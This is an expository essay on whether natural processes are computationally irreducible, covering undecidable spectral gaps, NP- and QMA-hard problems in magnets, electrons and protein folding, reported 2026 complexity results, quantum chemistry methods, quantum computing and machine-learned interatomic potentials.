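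Zwirn and Delahaye suggest that the process leading from inanimate matter to life might be irreducible. They think we could then never understand life, because understanding something means being able to predict or at least anticipate it. That seems too strong, since even an irreducible process can have features that are easy to predict. In rule 30, we can prove that row $n$ is $2n+1$ cells wide and has a black cell at each end, even if the colour of the middle cell is hard to find. A reasoner might likewise derive some features of living things without being able to calculate which species would evolve.

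## Does the theory of computation rule out shortcuts through natural processes?

Nobody has proved that rule 30 has no shortcut, but there are proofs that some questions about magnets, electrons and folded chains have no fast general method. Most of these proofs assume something unproved, such as P ≠ NP. The proofs also concern whole families of systems, and the hard members of a family may never occur in nature.

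| Question | Difficulty in general | Assumption needed to conclude that there is no fast general method |
|---|---|---|
| Does an infinite material have an energy gap? | Undecidable: no program answers correctly in every case | None, but the material must be infinite |
| What is the lowest energy of a group of electrons? | QMA-hard | Quantum computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check |
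| What is the lowest energy of a disordered magnet or a simplified protein? | NP-hard | P and NP differ |

### Computers hidden in materials

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will halt on that input. Physicists have extended this result to materials by designing interactions that carry out a computation.

Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008), in *More Really is Different*, used the Ising model, a grid of spins that each take the value 0 or 1 and interact only with their neighbours. They designed small blocks of spins that work like logic gates. When a magnetic field fixes the input spins on one edge of a block, the block's lowest-energy state, called its ground state, has the correct output spins on the opposite edge. Repeating these blocks across an infinite grid gives a magnet whose ground state records every step of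 a cellular automaton, with later steps further down the grid. One cellular automaton, rule 110, can run any program, so no algorithm can work out the ground state of every such magnet.

Gu and colleagues then added blocks whose spins become all 0 or all 1, depending on the input. The magnetization, the share of spins in state 1, then depends on what the automaton does, so it is undecidable too. They think this supports Anderson and conclude that even a theory of everything might not be enough to derive the laws of large-scale matter.

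Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, proved a similar result for the spectral gap, the energy needed to raise a quantum system from its ground state to the next state. For every whole number $n$, they constructed a set of interactions between neighbouring particles on a square grid. The infinite grid has a gap of at least 1 if a certain universal computer halts on input $n$, and no gap otherwise. A program that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve Turing's halting problem.

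One objection is that real materials are finite. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists consider any finite system with finite energy computable. They reply that to understand finite systems, physicists need ideas such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite ones. That is a good point about understanding, but Laplace's demon could calculate a real magnet's magnetization without the idea of a phase transition.

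The spectral gap result is more troubling for a reasoner with limited computing power. In some of these models, every sample up to a certain size looks gapless, but larger samples have a gap of 1. No program can calculate this threshold from the interactions in every case, so a reasoner who simulates larger and larger samples can't know when to stop. But Cubitt and colleagues call their models "highly artificial". Each particle needs an enormous number of possible states, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold if the interactions changed slightly.

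One such change removes the undecidability from a later version for one-dimensional chains. That version divides the chain into segments that each run a copy of the computation, and a delicate balance of energies sets the segments' length. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, added a tiny energy $\varepsilon$ to the state that marks the end of a segment. However small $\varepsilon$ is, checking chains up to a fixed length is then enough to determine whether there is a gap. Other small changes might leave the undecidability intact, but a material that needs perfectly tuned interactions is unlikely to occur in nature.

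### Electrons

QMA is the quantum version of NP. It contains the yes-or-no problems for which a quantum computer can quickly check a proof of "yes", where the proof may itself be a quantum state. A problem is QMA-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in QMA. Researchers believe that even quantum computers cannot solve such problems quickly.

Schuch and Verstraete (2007), in *Computational Complexity of interacting electrons and fundamental limitations of Density Functional Theory*, studied electrons that hop between the sites of a grid and repel each other when two share a site. They proved that finding the ground-state energy is QMA-hard if one can choose a separate magnetic field for each site to encode the problem to be solved.

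They drew a conclusion about density functional theory (DFT), the most widely used method for calculating the behavior of electrons. DFT replaces the full wavefunction with the density $\rho$ of electrons at each point. For electrons in an electric potential $V$, the ground-state energy is

$$E_0 = \min_\rho \left\{ \int V(r)\,\rho(r)\,dr + F[\rho] \right\}$$

where $F$ is the same for every system. Schuch and Verstraete used a version that also includes magnetic fields. If anyone found an efficient way to calculate $F$ accurately, they could solve every problem in QMA efficiently, so there is probably no such way. But the proof requires the error to shrink as the number of electrons grows. Schuch and Verstraete note that a constant error is usually good enough in practice, and that DFT with approximate versions of $F$ is very successful.

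No ordinary molecule has a separately adjusted magnetic field at each atom. The problem remains QMA-hard without the fields if the calculation uses a fixed number of electrons and a fixed set of orbitals (the allowed shapes for single-electron waves). The proof of this uses the choice of orbitals to encode the problem. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the problem is QMA-hard even without magnetic fields or a restricted set of orbitals. That proof uses nuclei that each have the charge of a single proton, and their positions encode the problem.

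This is much closer to chemistry, but the positions of the nuclei are fixed in the proof, while in a real molecule the nuclei move until the forces on them balance. Leimkuhler, Kronenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum algorithm for weakly correlated molecular electronic ground states with sub-quintic scaling*, report that only a small fraction of molecules in such arrangements have strongly correlated electrons, which are the hardest to calculate. For the rest, they describe a quantum algorithm that takes roughly $n^{4.8}$ operations for $n$ orbitals, up to a constant factor. Their proof assumes that the spectral gap does not shrink as the molecule grows, which held in their approximate calculations on chains of up to 64 units of the amino acid alanine.

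### Frustrated magnets and folded chains

In a spin glass, such as copper containing a little manganese, some pairs of spins have less energy when they point the same way and others when they point in opposite ways. If each spin $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the energy is

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

where $J_{ij}$ is positive for pairs that favor the same direction and negative for pairs that favor opposite directions.

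Take three spins in a triangle, with $J = -1$ for every pair. If two spins point up and one points down, two pairs are opposite and one is not, so $E = -1 - 1 + 1 = -1$. If all three point the same way, $E = 3$. No arrangement reaches $-3$, because three spins with only two possible directions cannot all be opposite to one another. Physicists call this frustration. Six of the eight arrangements share the lowest energy. In a large magnet, frustrated loops overlap, so flipping a spin to improve one loop can make another worse.

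Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding the ground state of a spin glass on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard. On a flat grid without an external magnetic field, a polynomial-time algorithm can find it. Even in three dimensions, finding the ground state doesn't require trying every arrangement. A program can build up the grid one spin at a time and record only the lowest energy so far for each arrangement of the exposed layer. For a cube of $10 \times 10 \times 10$ spins, this reduces the number of cases from $2^{1000}$ to about $2^{100}$ for each spin added. That is still too many to compute, but a cube of $5 \times 5 \times 5$ spins needs only about 34 million cases per spin, which a laptop can handle.

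Lattice proteins are another example. In the simplest model, a protein is a chain of beads on a grid, each either hydrophobic (H, water-avoiding) or polar (P). A fold gains one unit of stability for every pair of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. The chain HPPH gains nothing when straight and one unit when bent into a square. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard on a cubic grid, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid.

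A chain of 100 beads has more than $10^{60}$ possible folds on a cubic grid. But a few years before the hardness proofs, William Hart and Sorin Istrail found a fast method that always achieves at least three-eighths of the best possible score. The proofs also allow any sequence of beads, including ones nobody would expect to find in an organism.

### Do physical systems find their lowest energy?

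Bringsjord and Taylor argue in *P=NP* (2004) that soap films solve an NP-hard problem, finding the shortest network that connects a set of points. When two glass plates with pins between them are dipped in soapy water, the film that forms is supposed to connect the pins with this network. If the film finds it quickly and a computer can simulate the film efficiently, then P = NP.

In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), Aaronson used two glass plates, copper rods and liquid soap to test whether a soap film forms the shortest network connecting the rods. With three or four rods it usually did, but with more it often failed. Dipping the same arrangement twice could produce different networks, some of which did not connect all the rods. The film stops at a local minimum, where every small change makes the network longer, even if a different network would be shorter. A rock stays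 in a mountain crevice for the same reason, although there is lower ground on the other side of the ridge.

Many materials get stuck in the same way. Window glass would have less energy as a crystal, but windows from the Middle Ages are still glass. Real spin glasses below their freezing temperature keep changing slowly for as long as experiments last. *Computational complexity of the landscape I* argues that when a problem is NP-hard, a system that moves gradually towards lower energy will encounter exponentially many local minima and take exponentially long to reach the lowest ones. This applies to the hardest cases of the problem, and easy cases may have few such minima.

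We can use hardness to predict how materials behave. In 1996 Seth Lloyd showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any quantum system with local interactions. If every spin glass quickly reached its ground state, a quantum computer could imitate the process and solve NP-hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, so they should expect some spin glasses to stay stuck above their ground states. To predict how such a magnet behaves, we need to know the state it actually reaches, which depends on how it was cooled, rather than its ground state.

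Proteins usually fold reliably, although some, such as the prions that cause BSE and other diseases, sometimes misfold. Aaronson thinks natural selection is responsible for this reliability, because an organism that depended on a protein that folded unpredictably would be at a disadvantage. If someone designed an artificial protein to encode a hard 3-SAT problem, we would have no reason to expect it to fold quickly.

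Random cases can also be easier than the worst case. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model of a spin glass, every pair of spins interacts with a random strength. In 2019 Andrea Montanari published an algorithm that almost always gets within any chosen percentage of the lowest energy, in a number of steps that grows as the square of the number of spins. His proof assumed a property of the energy landscape that physicists expected to hold. The lowest energy per spin is also nearly the same in every large sample, so a formula by Giorgio Parisi can predict it. Neither result gives the exact arrangement of spins with the lowest energy, and an arrangement with almost the same energy can look completely different.

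Not all random cases are easy, though, so we can't assume that only specially constructed problems are hard. David Gamarnik and Aukosh Jagannath studied random models in which spins interact in groups of four or a larger even number. They proved that a broad class of algorithms similar to Montanari's cannot get arbitrarily close to the lowest energy in these models.

### Evolution as a search

Evolution can also get stuck at a local optimum, where any single mutation makes the organism less fit. Biologists have usually assumed that a population can at least reach such a peak fairly quickly. In his doctoral thesis, *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, Aaronson describes many physical systems as performing this kind of local search. He also asks why local optima are so easy to find in real-world problems, since for some problems finding even a local optimum seems to be hard.

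*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Artem Kaznatcheev, 2019) applies this to genes. If each gene affects fitness independently, a population can improve one gene at a time and reach the peak after at most as many improvements as there are genes. But if the effect of each gene depends on just two others, there are fitness landscapes on which every uphill path from some starting points is exponentially long. Under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, no evolutionary process can quickly find a local peak on all such landscapes.

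Nobody knows how common these landscapes are in nature. Kaznatcheev points to Richard Lenski's experiment with *E. coli*, whose fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations in a constant environment. This is consistent with a hard landscape, but also with an easy one that has a very large number of small improvements.

Organisms are more difficult to derive if the fitness landscape is hard. On an easy landscape, a reasoner might skip the history, calculate the fittest design and expect to find organisms similar to it. But evolution might not have produced the fittest design anywhere on a hard landscape, so the reasoner would need to know how far evolution had got and by what route.

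Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) presents a theory of how organisms come to respond correctly to their surroundings. Suppose a cell detects $n$ chemicals and should make a certain enzyme only when all the chemicals in a particular set are present. Under simple conditions, evolution can find this rule in a polynomial number of generations, because partly correct versions do better than bad ones. But suppose the cell should make the enzyme only when an odd number of the chemicals in the set are present. If each chemical is equally likely to be present or absent, a version that uses a different set is right exactly half the time, however large the difference. Natural selection then has no gradual improvements to act on, and with 100 chemicals there are about $10^{30}$ sets to try.

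Valiant's result about odd numbers depends on his model of evolution but not on P ≠ NP, and it is hard to see why a cell would need such a rule. The theory is more useful for identifying kinds of behavior that evolution is unlikely to produce than for calculating how long it took to produce a brain.

### The hardness results of 2026

The exponential time hypothesis, which OpenAI and Anthropic refuted in October 2026, proposed a lower limit on the time needed to solve 3-SAT. According to *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's refutation on October 16 with no human input, writing 14 million tokens (words or parts of words).

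Many other results had assumed the hypothesis or its stronger version, SETH, which was also refuted. For example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk had shown that if SETH is true, no method for counting the edits separating two strings of length $n$, such as two DNA sequences, is substantially faster than the textbook method, which takes about $n^2$ steps. Such conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow stresses in Computational Complexity, but the arguments that relied on these hypotheses no longer support them.

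The proofs that spin-glass and lattice-protein problems are NP-hard do not rely on the exponential time hypothesis, so they still hold. P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow explains that the new algorithms are far too slow to give subexponential methods for every problem in NP.

OpenAI's algorithm for 3-SAT takes roughly

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

steps. Suppose we ignore the constant hidden in the $O$ and set $n$ to $2^{266}$, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. The algorithm would then take about $2^{0.49n}$ steps, more than the $2^{0.39n}$ or so that a method from 2019 needs. In fact it would do even worse because, as Szeider found, it simply tries every possibility at any size that could exist in our universe. A simpler version in the main text of OpenAI's paper does so on every input with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables.

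*Towards Analyzing Formic Acid Using Classical and Quantum Methods* (2026) expresses a common intuition that nature deals with hard cases by finding very good approximations. But the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that finding good approximations can be NP-hard too. OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof of this conjecture in October 2026, which showed that some problems are harder than anyone had proved before.

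The conjecture is about sets of constraints, each of which links two variables so that each value of one allows exactly one value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find by guessing the value of one variable and following the constraints to the others. But if we know only that either at least 99% of them can hold at once or no more than 1% can, the conjecture says that it is NP-hard to tell which, provided each variable has enough possible values. If this is true, many optimization problems are NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse*.

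One of these problems, Max-Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. This is the same as finding the ground state of a magnet in which every linked pair of spins favors opposite directions. In the frustrated triangle, the best division cuts two of the three links. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a fast method that achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum on average. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list that Fortnow compiled, includes a direct proof that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

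That applies to networks in which any point can link to any other. In most materials, atoms interact mainly with their neighbours, which makes approximation much easier. For a spin glass on a cubic grid, we can cut the grid into blocks of $b \times b \times b$ spins and find the lowest energy of each block separately. The only error comes from the links between blocks, which are about $1/b$ of the total. For a fixed $b$, the computing time grows in proportion to the size of the grid, so we can approximate the lowest energy efficiently even though finding the exact ground state is NP-hard.

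## How much of chemistry can be calculated from quantum mechanics?

Chemists have always had to approximate. In 1929, three years after Erwin Schrödinger published his equation, Paul Dirac wrote that physicists now knew all the laws behind chemistry. The only difficulty, he thought, was that applying them exactly "leads to equations much too complicated to be soluble". He called for approximate methods that would explain the main features of atoms and molecules without too much computation.

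A simple count shows the problem. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. Suppose we store their wavefunction on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, or 1,000 points in all. If the electrons moved independently, 28 lists of 1,000 numbers would be enough. But electrons repel each other, so where one is likely to be depends on where all the others are. The wavefunction therefore needs a separate number for every combination of positions:

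$$(10^3)^{28} = 10^{84}$$

That is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Electrons are identical, so swapping two of them only changes the sign of the wavefunction, and we can store fewer numbers. About $10^{63}$ still remain once we include the two directions of each electron's spin.

### Why real molecules are easier than the count suggests

The count allows for any wavefunction at all, but the ground states of real molecules have a great deal of structure. Propane, for example, has 26 electrons, 13 with each spin. In the smallest set of orbitals that chemists use for it, there are 23 orbitals, each with room for one electron of each spin. The number of ways to fill them is

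$$\binom{23}{13}^2 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{12}$$

A research group calculated propane's energy using all of these arrangements, which was a record at the time. *Go Green* (Loos, Damour and colleagues, 2024) showed that a program can come within about a millionth of a hartree (the atomic unit of energy) with far less computation. The program adds the most important arrangements first, and only a tiny fraction of the total contribute significantly.

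Distance also makes the calculation easier, because electrons at one end of a long molecule hardly respond to the exact positions of electrons at the other end. A program can therefore ignore most of the connections between them. *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested this on chains of 20 to 120 carbon atoms with hydrogens attached. The computing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the chain. For chains of up to 20 carbons, where the results could be compared with experiments, the error per carbon stayed about the same.

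The QMA-hardness proofs suggest that some ground states are still very hard to find, but propane is not one of the cases constructed in those proofs.

### A ladder of approximations

Chemists usually aim for an error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole (kcal/mol), which they call chemical accuracy. Breaking a bond between two carbon atoms typically takes 80 or 90 kcal/mol, so this may seem stricter than necessary. But the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on the energy barrier $E$ that the molecules have to cross:

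$$\text{rate} \propto e^{-E/RT}$$

At room temperature, $RT$ is about 0.6 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier therefore changes the predicted rate by a factor of about five, and an error of 5 kcal/mol by a factor of more than 4,000.

The Hartree–Fock method treats each electron as if it moved through the average cloud of all the others. It leaves out correlation, the way electrons avoid each other from moment to moment. The method still gives water a bond angle of about 106°, close to the measured 104.5°, but it wrongly predicts that a fluorine molecule should fall apart into two atoms.

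DFT, which works with electron density, includes correlation with little computation, but chemists have to approximate the part of the energy that comes from the electrons' interactions. The simplest version, the local density approximation (LDA), treats the electrons at each point as part of a uniform gas of the same density. Researchers have often tuned the more accurate versions to match experiments. A reasoner that had never observed any chemistry could not do that, but it could tune them to match more accurate calculations on small molecules.

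Coupled cluster methods start from the Hartree–Fock state $\Phi$ and correct it:

$$\Psi = e^{T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots}\,\Phi$$

Here $T_1$ moves one electron into an empty orbital, $T_2$ moves two together, and so on. Expanding the exponential $e^{T_2}$ gives a term $\tfrac{1}{2}T_2^2$, which describes two pairs of electrons moving at once, so the program doesn't need to calculate most four-electron moves separately. The version called CCSD stops at $T_2$. CCSD(T) adds an estimate of $T_3$, and chemists call it the gold standard. According to *Hybrid HPC-Quantum Simulations* (2026), its error is about 1 kcal/mol.

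Full configuration interaction, or exact diagonalization, includes every arrangement of the electrons in a chosen set of orbitals. Its answer is exact only for those orbitals, so an earlier record calculation, on propane, was exact only for a fairly crude approximation of the molecule. *Breaking the Quadrillion Determinant Barrier in Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction* (Shayit, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports the current record, a calculation on a single magnesium atom that used more than $10^{15}$ arrangements and took 8.6 hours on 1,500 computing nodes.

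The typical growth rates below come from Gundlach, Sharkey and colleagues (2025), *Quantum Advantage in Computational Chemistry?*. $N$ is the number of orbitals or similar functions that the calculation uses. The errors are rough estimates and vary a lot between molecules.

| Method | What it leaves out | Cost grows like | Doubling $N$ multiplies the cost by | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
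| Hartree–Fock | Correlation | $N^4$ | 16 | Tens of kcal/mol or more when bonds break |
| DFT | The exact interaction energy | $N^3$ | 8 | A few kcal/mol, sometimes much more |
| CCSD | Most joint moves of three or more electrons | $N^6$ | 64 | Several kcal/mol |
| CCSD(T) | Part of the three-electron moves and most larger ones | $N^7$ | 128 | About 1 kcal/mol for ordinary molecules |
| Full configuration interaction | Nothing, for the chosen orbitals | $4^N$ | $4^N$ | None, for the chosen orbitals |

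### Band gaps

Even polynomial growth can make a calculation too expensive. The band gap of a solid is a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell can absorb. Physicists can estimate it with LDA, whose cost grows like the cube of the number of electrons, or with a method called GW, which describes more accurately how electrons shield one another's charge. The cost of conventional GW grows like the fourth power. Suppose that for 100 electrons LDA takes one minute and GW takes 100 minutes:

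| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Better algorithms have since made the GW column far too pessimistic. Thomas, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticGW-GPU*, replaced the full set of orbitals with random samples, so the amount of computation grows only slightly faster than the number of electrons. They used about 1,000 graphics processors to calculate energy levels in a silicon cluster with 35,144 electrons in minutes. The same calculation would take almost 3 million years on the original machine at the rate in the table.

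Accuracy has improved less. *Many-body perturbation theory vs. density functional theory* (Großmann, Thieme and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods with measured band gaps. LDA typically gives gaps about 50% too small. On the 94 materials that all the tested methods could handle, the average error was 0.58 electronvolts (eV) for the better of two leading DFT versions, 0.46 eV for a version of GW that needs less computation, and about 0.3 eV for the best version of GW. These errors are large compared with silicon's band gap of 1.1 eV, so nobody can yet promise an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material.

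Some of the disagreement came from the experiments. For beryllium selenide, the best version of GW gave 3.98 eV, while the benchmark listed a measurement of 5.5 eV. Großmann and colleagues found a later experiment that gave 3.8 eV and concluded that the earlier one had probably measured a different gap in the same material.

A calculation can also agree with experiment by luck. The calculated gap for diamond was 5.64 eV, close to the measured 5.5 eV. But the calculation left out the vibrations of the atoms, which lower the gap by about 0.4 eV, and another error in the method happened to cancel most of this. A reasoner without experiments would find it hard to know when errors will cancel like this. It would do better to use methods like coupled cluster, where it can add more terms and see whether the answer changes.

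### From quarks to hydrogen molecules

Chemists take the masses and charges of atomic nuclei as given, but physicists have begun to calculate the properties of nuclei too. Quantum chromodynamics describes how the quarks inside protons and neutrons interact. In *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses* (2009), Dürr, Fodor and colleagues used this theory to calculate the masses of protons, neutrons and related particles. They replaced space and time with a grid, repeated the calculation at three grid spacings, and extrapolated the results to zero spacing.

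The theory has three adjustable numbers in this calculation, which are two quark masses and the strength of the force. Dürr and colleagues set these using the measured masses of three particles. They calculated that the average mass of the proton and neutron is 0.936 GeV, with an uncertainty of about 0.03 GeV. The measured value is 0.939 GeV. This is a real derivation, because about 95% of that mass comes from the energy of the quarks and the fields that bind them, and very little comes from the quark masses.

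For larger nuclei, physicists usually start from protons and neutrons. Epelbaum, Krebs and colleagues (2011), in *Ab initio calculation of the Hoyle state*, calculated the energy of an excited state of carbon-12 through which stars make almost all of their carbon. They got −85 ± 3 MeV, and the measured value is −84.51 MeV. In this field "ab initio" allows some fitting. *Ab initio calculation of the Hoyle state and a new look* (2011) defines it as fitting the forces only to systems of up to four protons and neutrons, then predicting larger nuclei.

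This calculation was a considerable achievement, but it is too imprecise to show that stars make carbon. Whether they do depends on how close the state's energy is to the combined energy of helium-4 and beryllium-8, the two nuclei that merge to form it. The measured difference is only 0.29 MeV, a tenth of the uncertainty in the calculation. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had predicted the state in the 1950s by working backwards from the large amount of carbon in the universe, because stars could not have made enough of it without such a state.

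Calculations on the smallest molecules are far more precise. In 2019 Mariusz Puchalski and colleagues calculated the energy needed to split a hydrogen molecule into two atoms, including the effects of relativity and the motion of the nuclei. Their result agreed with a measurement published the same year to within one part in a billion. For nitrogen, which has 14 electrons, Lee and colleagues found that the error of the coupled cluster method falls steadily as one adds terms, and that the amount of computation required seems to grow only polynomially with the accuracy.

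### Iron, enzymes and long chains of reactions

Coupled cluster works best when one arrangement of the electrons dominates. In strongly correlated systems, many arrangements matter about equally, and *The Convergence Frontier* (2026) notes that CCSD(T) can then fail. This often happens with metals such as iron, which can have several unpaired electrons per atom.

The best-known example is the FeMo-cofactor, a cluster containing seven iron atoms and one molybdenum atom. It is the active site of nitrogenase, the enzyme that bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. A standard model of the cluster has 113 electrons in 76 orbitals, which allows more than $10^{35}$ arrangements. Many researchers thought that only a quantum computer could find its ground-state energy accurately.

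Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, found it with ordinary computers, to within about 1.25 kcal/mol. They realised that the low-energy states are individually fairly simple and that the hard part is working out which is lowest. They therefore did the following:

1. They listed 35 patterns of up and down spins on the metal atoms. Including the different places for the remaining electrons gave 78,750 starting points.
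2. They ran Hartree–Fock from each starting point and kept the 24 best results for each pattern, 840 in all.
3. They ranked these with CCSD and kept the best for more accurate versions of coupled cluster.
4. They compared the leading candidates with an independent method and extrapolated both sets of results to estimate the exact energy.

An earlier calculation was off by about 63 kcal/mol. The new result relies on extrapolations that have no formal proof, but the two methods agreed closely. At least two of the spin patterns had the same energy to within the uncertainty.

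The calculation also used a lot of information from experiments. Zhai and colleagues took the atoms' positions from X-ray measurements of the enzyme, and the cluster's charge and total spin from other experiments. Someone trying to derive nitrogenase from physics would have to find this cluster among all the others that the same elements could form.

To explain how the enzyme works, chemists need the energies of the intermediate states that form as electrons, protons and nitrogen arrive, as well as the energy of the resting cluster. DFT studies disagree about the intermediate states because the results depend heavily on which version of DFT they use. Zhai and colleagues think that coupled cluster data combined with machine learning could now settle many of these disagreements.

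Small errors can add up over a long series of reactions. Suppose a series has ten steps, and at each step a molecule can react in two ways, only one of which leads to the final product. If the two energy barriers are equal, half the molecules go each way at each step and about 0.1% reach the end. If the barrier for the reaction that leads to the product is 1 kcal/mol lower at every step, about 84% react that way each time and 18% reach the end. Errors in a real calculation would partly cancel, but even chemical accuracy might not be enough to tell whether a long route from simple chemicals to the first living things would have worked.

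### Would a quantum computer help?

A quantum computer can store a wavefunction in the joint state of its quantum bits, so it doesn't need $10^{84}$ separate numbers. The standard way to find a ground-state energy is quantum phase estimation. The computer prepares a guess at the ground state, then measures its energy. If the guess has overlap $S$ with the true ground state, the measurement gives the right energy with probability $S^2$, so finding that energy takes about $1/S^2$ attempts.

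A good guess is hard to find for a large system. Suppose a material consists of 1,000 separate pieces and our guess for each has an overlap of 0.95. The total overlap is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5 \times 10^{-23}$, so we would need more than $10^{44}$ attempts. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem in the FeMo-cofactor, where the best single arrangement they tried had a squared overlap of only about $10^{-7}$.

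Improving the guess for each piece can avoid this. But Lee and colleagues argue that if an ordinary computer can find a guess that good, it can probably calculate the energy accurately too. They also found no sign that the amount of computation the best ordinary methods need grows exponentially in the examples they studied, which included models of magnets and superconductors. They concluded that nobody has yet shown that quantum computers would be exponentially faster at finding ground-state energies across most of chemistry. They did not rule out smaller speed-ups, which could still be very useful.

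*Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design of Fault Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2025) argues the opposite, that all ordinary methods require an amount of computation that grows exponentially, even if this growth is hidden. Its evidence includes tests in which running time grew exponentially for a method that selects the most important arrangements of electrons. But other methods might do better on the same molecules.

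The FeMo-cofactor result supports Lee and colleagues' argument. The improved starting states have an overlap of about 0.45, which would reduce the number of attempts from millions to about five, but ordinary computers found these states while solving the problem. Zhai and colleagues estimate that a calculation without extrapolation would take 22.9 hours on Frontier, one of the world's fastest supercomputers, if it ran with perfect efficiency. A recent estimate for a future quantum computer is 8.6 hours, which is a useful advantage but not an exponential one.

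Gundlach and colleagues estimated when quantum computers will become cheaper to use than ordinary computers. They assume that quantum hardware is now about $10^{13}$ times slower than ordinary hardware of the same price. If other overheads are ignored, a quantum method whose running time grows like $N^3$ would be faster than CCSD, which grows like $N^6$, only when $N$ is above about 20,000. As the hardware improves, they expect quantum computers to overtake full configuration interaction in 2031 or 2032 and CCSD(T) in the mid-2030s, but not to overtake DFT before 2050. These dates assume that good starting states are easy to prepare.

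The case for quantum computers is stronger for simulating how molecules move and react, which Lee and colleagues did not study. Lloyd showed that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate any system with local interactions, and it can do so without first finding the ground state. But atoms in a molecule vibrate so fast that a simulation usually has to advance by about a femtosecond at a time, so one second of chemistry takes about $10^{15}$ steps.

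## Do machine-learned models of atoms replace the physics or depend on it?

A machine-learned potential is a neural network trained on many quantum calculations to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. *UMA* (Wood, Dzamba and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a network can do in less than a second what takes hours with density functional theory (DFT). This seems to remove much of the computation needed to derive chemistry from physics, although someone must first choose which molecules to train on and run the quantum calculations for them.

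### How a potential works

UMA is a family of potentials from Meta. To find the energy of an arrangement of atoms, a UMA model does roughly the following:

1. It gives each atom a list of numbers that depends on its element and on the total charge and spin.
2. It updates each atom's list using the lists and positions of all the atoms within 6 ångströms (Å), a few times the length of a chemical bond. It repeats this several times, so information from more distant atoms arrives indirectly.
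3. It turns each atom's final list into an energy $\varepsilon_i$ and adds these together.
4. It finds the force on each atom from the slope of the total energy.

In symbols, if $r_i$ is the position of atom $i$,

$$E = \sum_i \varepsilon_i, \qquad F_i = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial r_i}$$

A simulation uses the forces to move every atom a tiny distance, then calculates the forces again.

Training adjusts the network until its answers match those of DFT as closely as possible. A common method is to minimize

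$$\sum_{\text{structures}} \left[ \left(E - E_{\text{DFT}}\right)^2 + w \sum_i \left|F_i - F_{i,\text{DFT}}\right|^2 \right]$$

where $w$ sets how much the forces count.

The computing time of a machine-learned model grows in proportion to the number of atoms, while that of DFT grows with the cube of the number. On one graphics processor, the small model UMA-S-1.2 can simulate 1,000 atoms at 24 steps a second. MACE-MPA-0, from another widely used family of potentials, runs at the same speed.

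### What the training data cost

Much of UMA's training data comes from OMol25, a dataset that Levine, Shuaibi and colleagues (2025) describe in *The Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25) Dataset, Evaluations, and Models*. It contains more than 140 million DFT calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms. The calculations took 6.6 billion core-hours, or about 750,000 years on a single processor core. Meta ran nearly all of them on servers that would otherwise have been idle.

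*Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) describes how some potentials trained on 400,000 carefully chosen structures matched or beat potentials trained on 250 times as many.

More parameters don't necessarily help either. The Matbench Discovery leaderboard ranks potentials mainly by how well they identify which inorganic crystals are stable. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) compares the 62 models that had a full set of scores in November 2026. DPA-4.1, which has 5 million parameters, scored almost as well as models with up to 700 million. The leader's F1 score, which penalizes both missed stable crystals and false alarms, was 0.935 out of 1, according to *ILMlip* (2026). That is very good, but the benchmark judges stability by DFT, so a perfect score would only mean perfect agreement with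 DFT.

A potential that perfectly reproduced the OMol25 data would also reproduce the errors of ωB97M-V, the version of DFT used to calculate them. ωB97M-V is one of the most accurate versions, but it still has a weighted average error of about 3.2 kcal/mol on GMTKN55, a standard set of chemistry problems.

### Tests outside the training data

Levine and colleagues kept some kinds of structure out of the training data and used them as tests. They also tested whether potentials can predict how the energy changes when the same atoms gain an electron, change spin or move apart. The table shows the average errors of two UMA models, in kcal/mol, compared with DFT.

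| Test | UMA-M-1.1 (medium) | UMA-S-1.2 (small, newer) |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical formulas | 1.38 | 1.07 |
| New pairings of a metal and an attached group | 1.13 | 1.55 |
| Proteins containing metals | 1.27 | 1.82 |
| New reactions | 1.77 | 2.20 |
| Adding or removing an electron | 3.15 | 4.08 |
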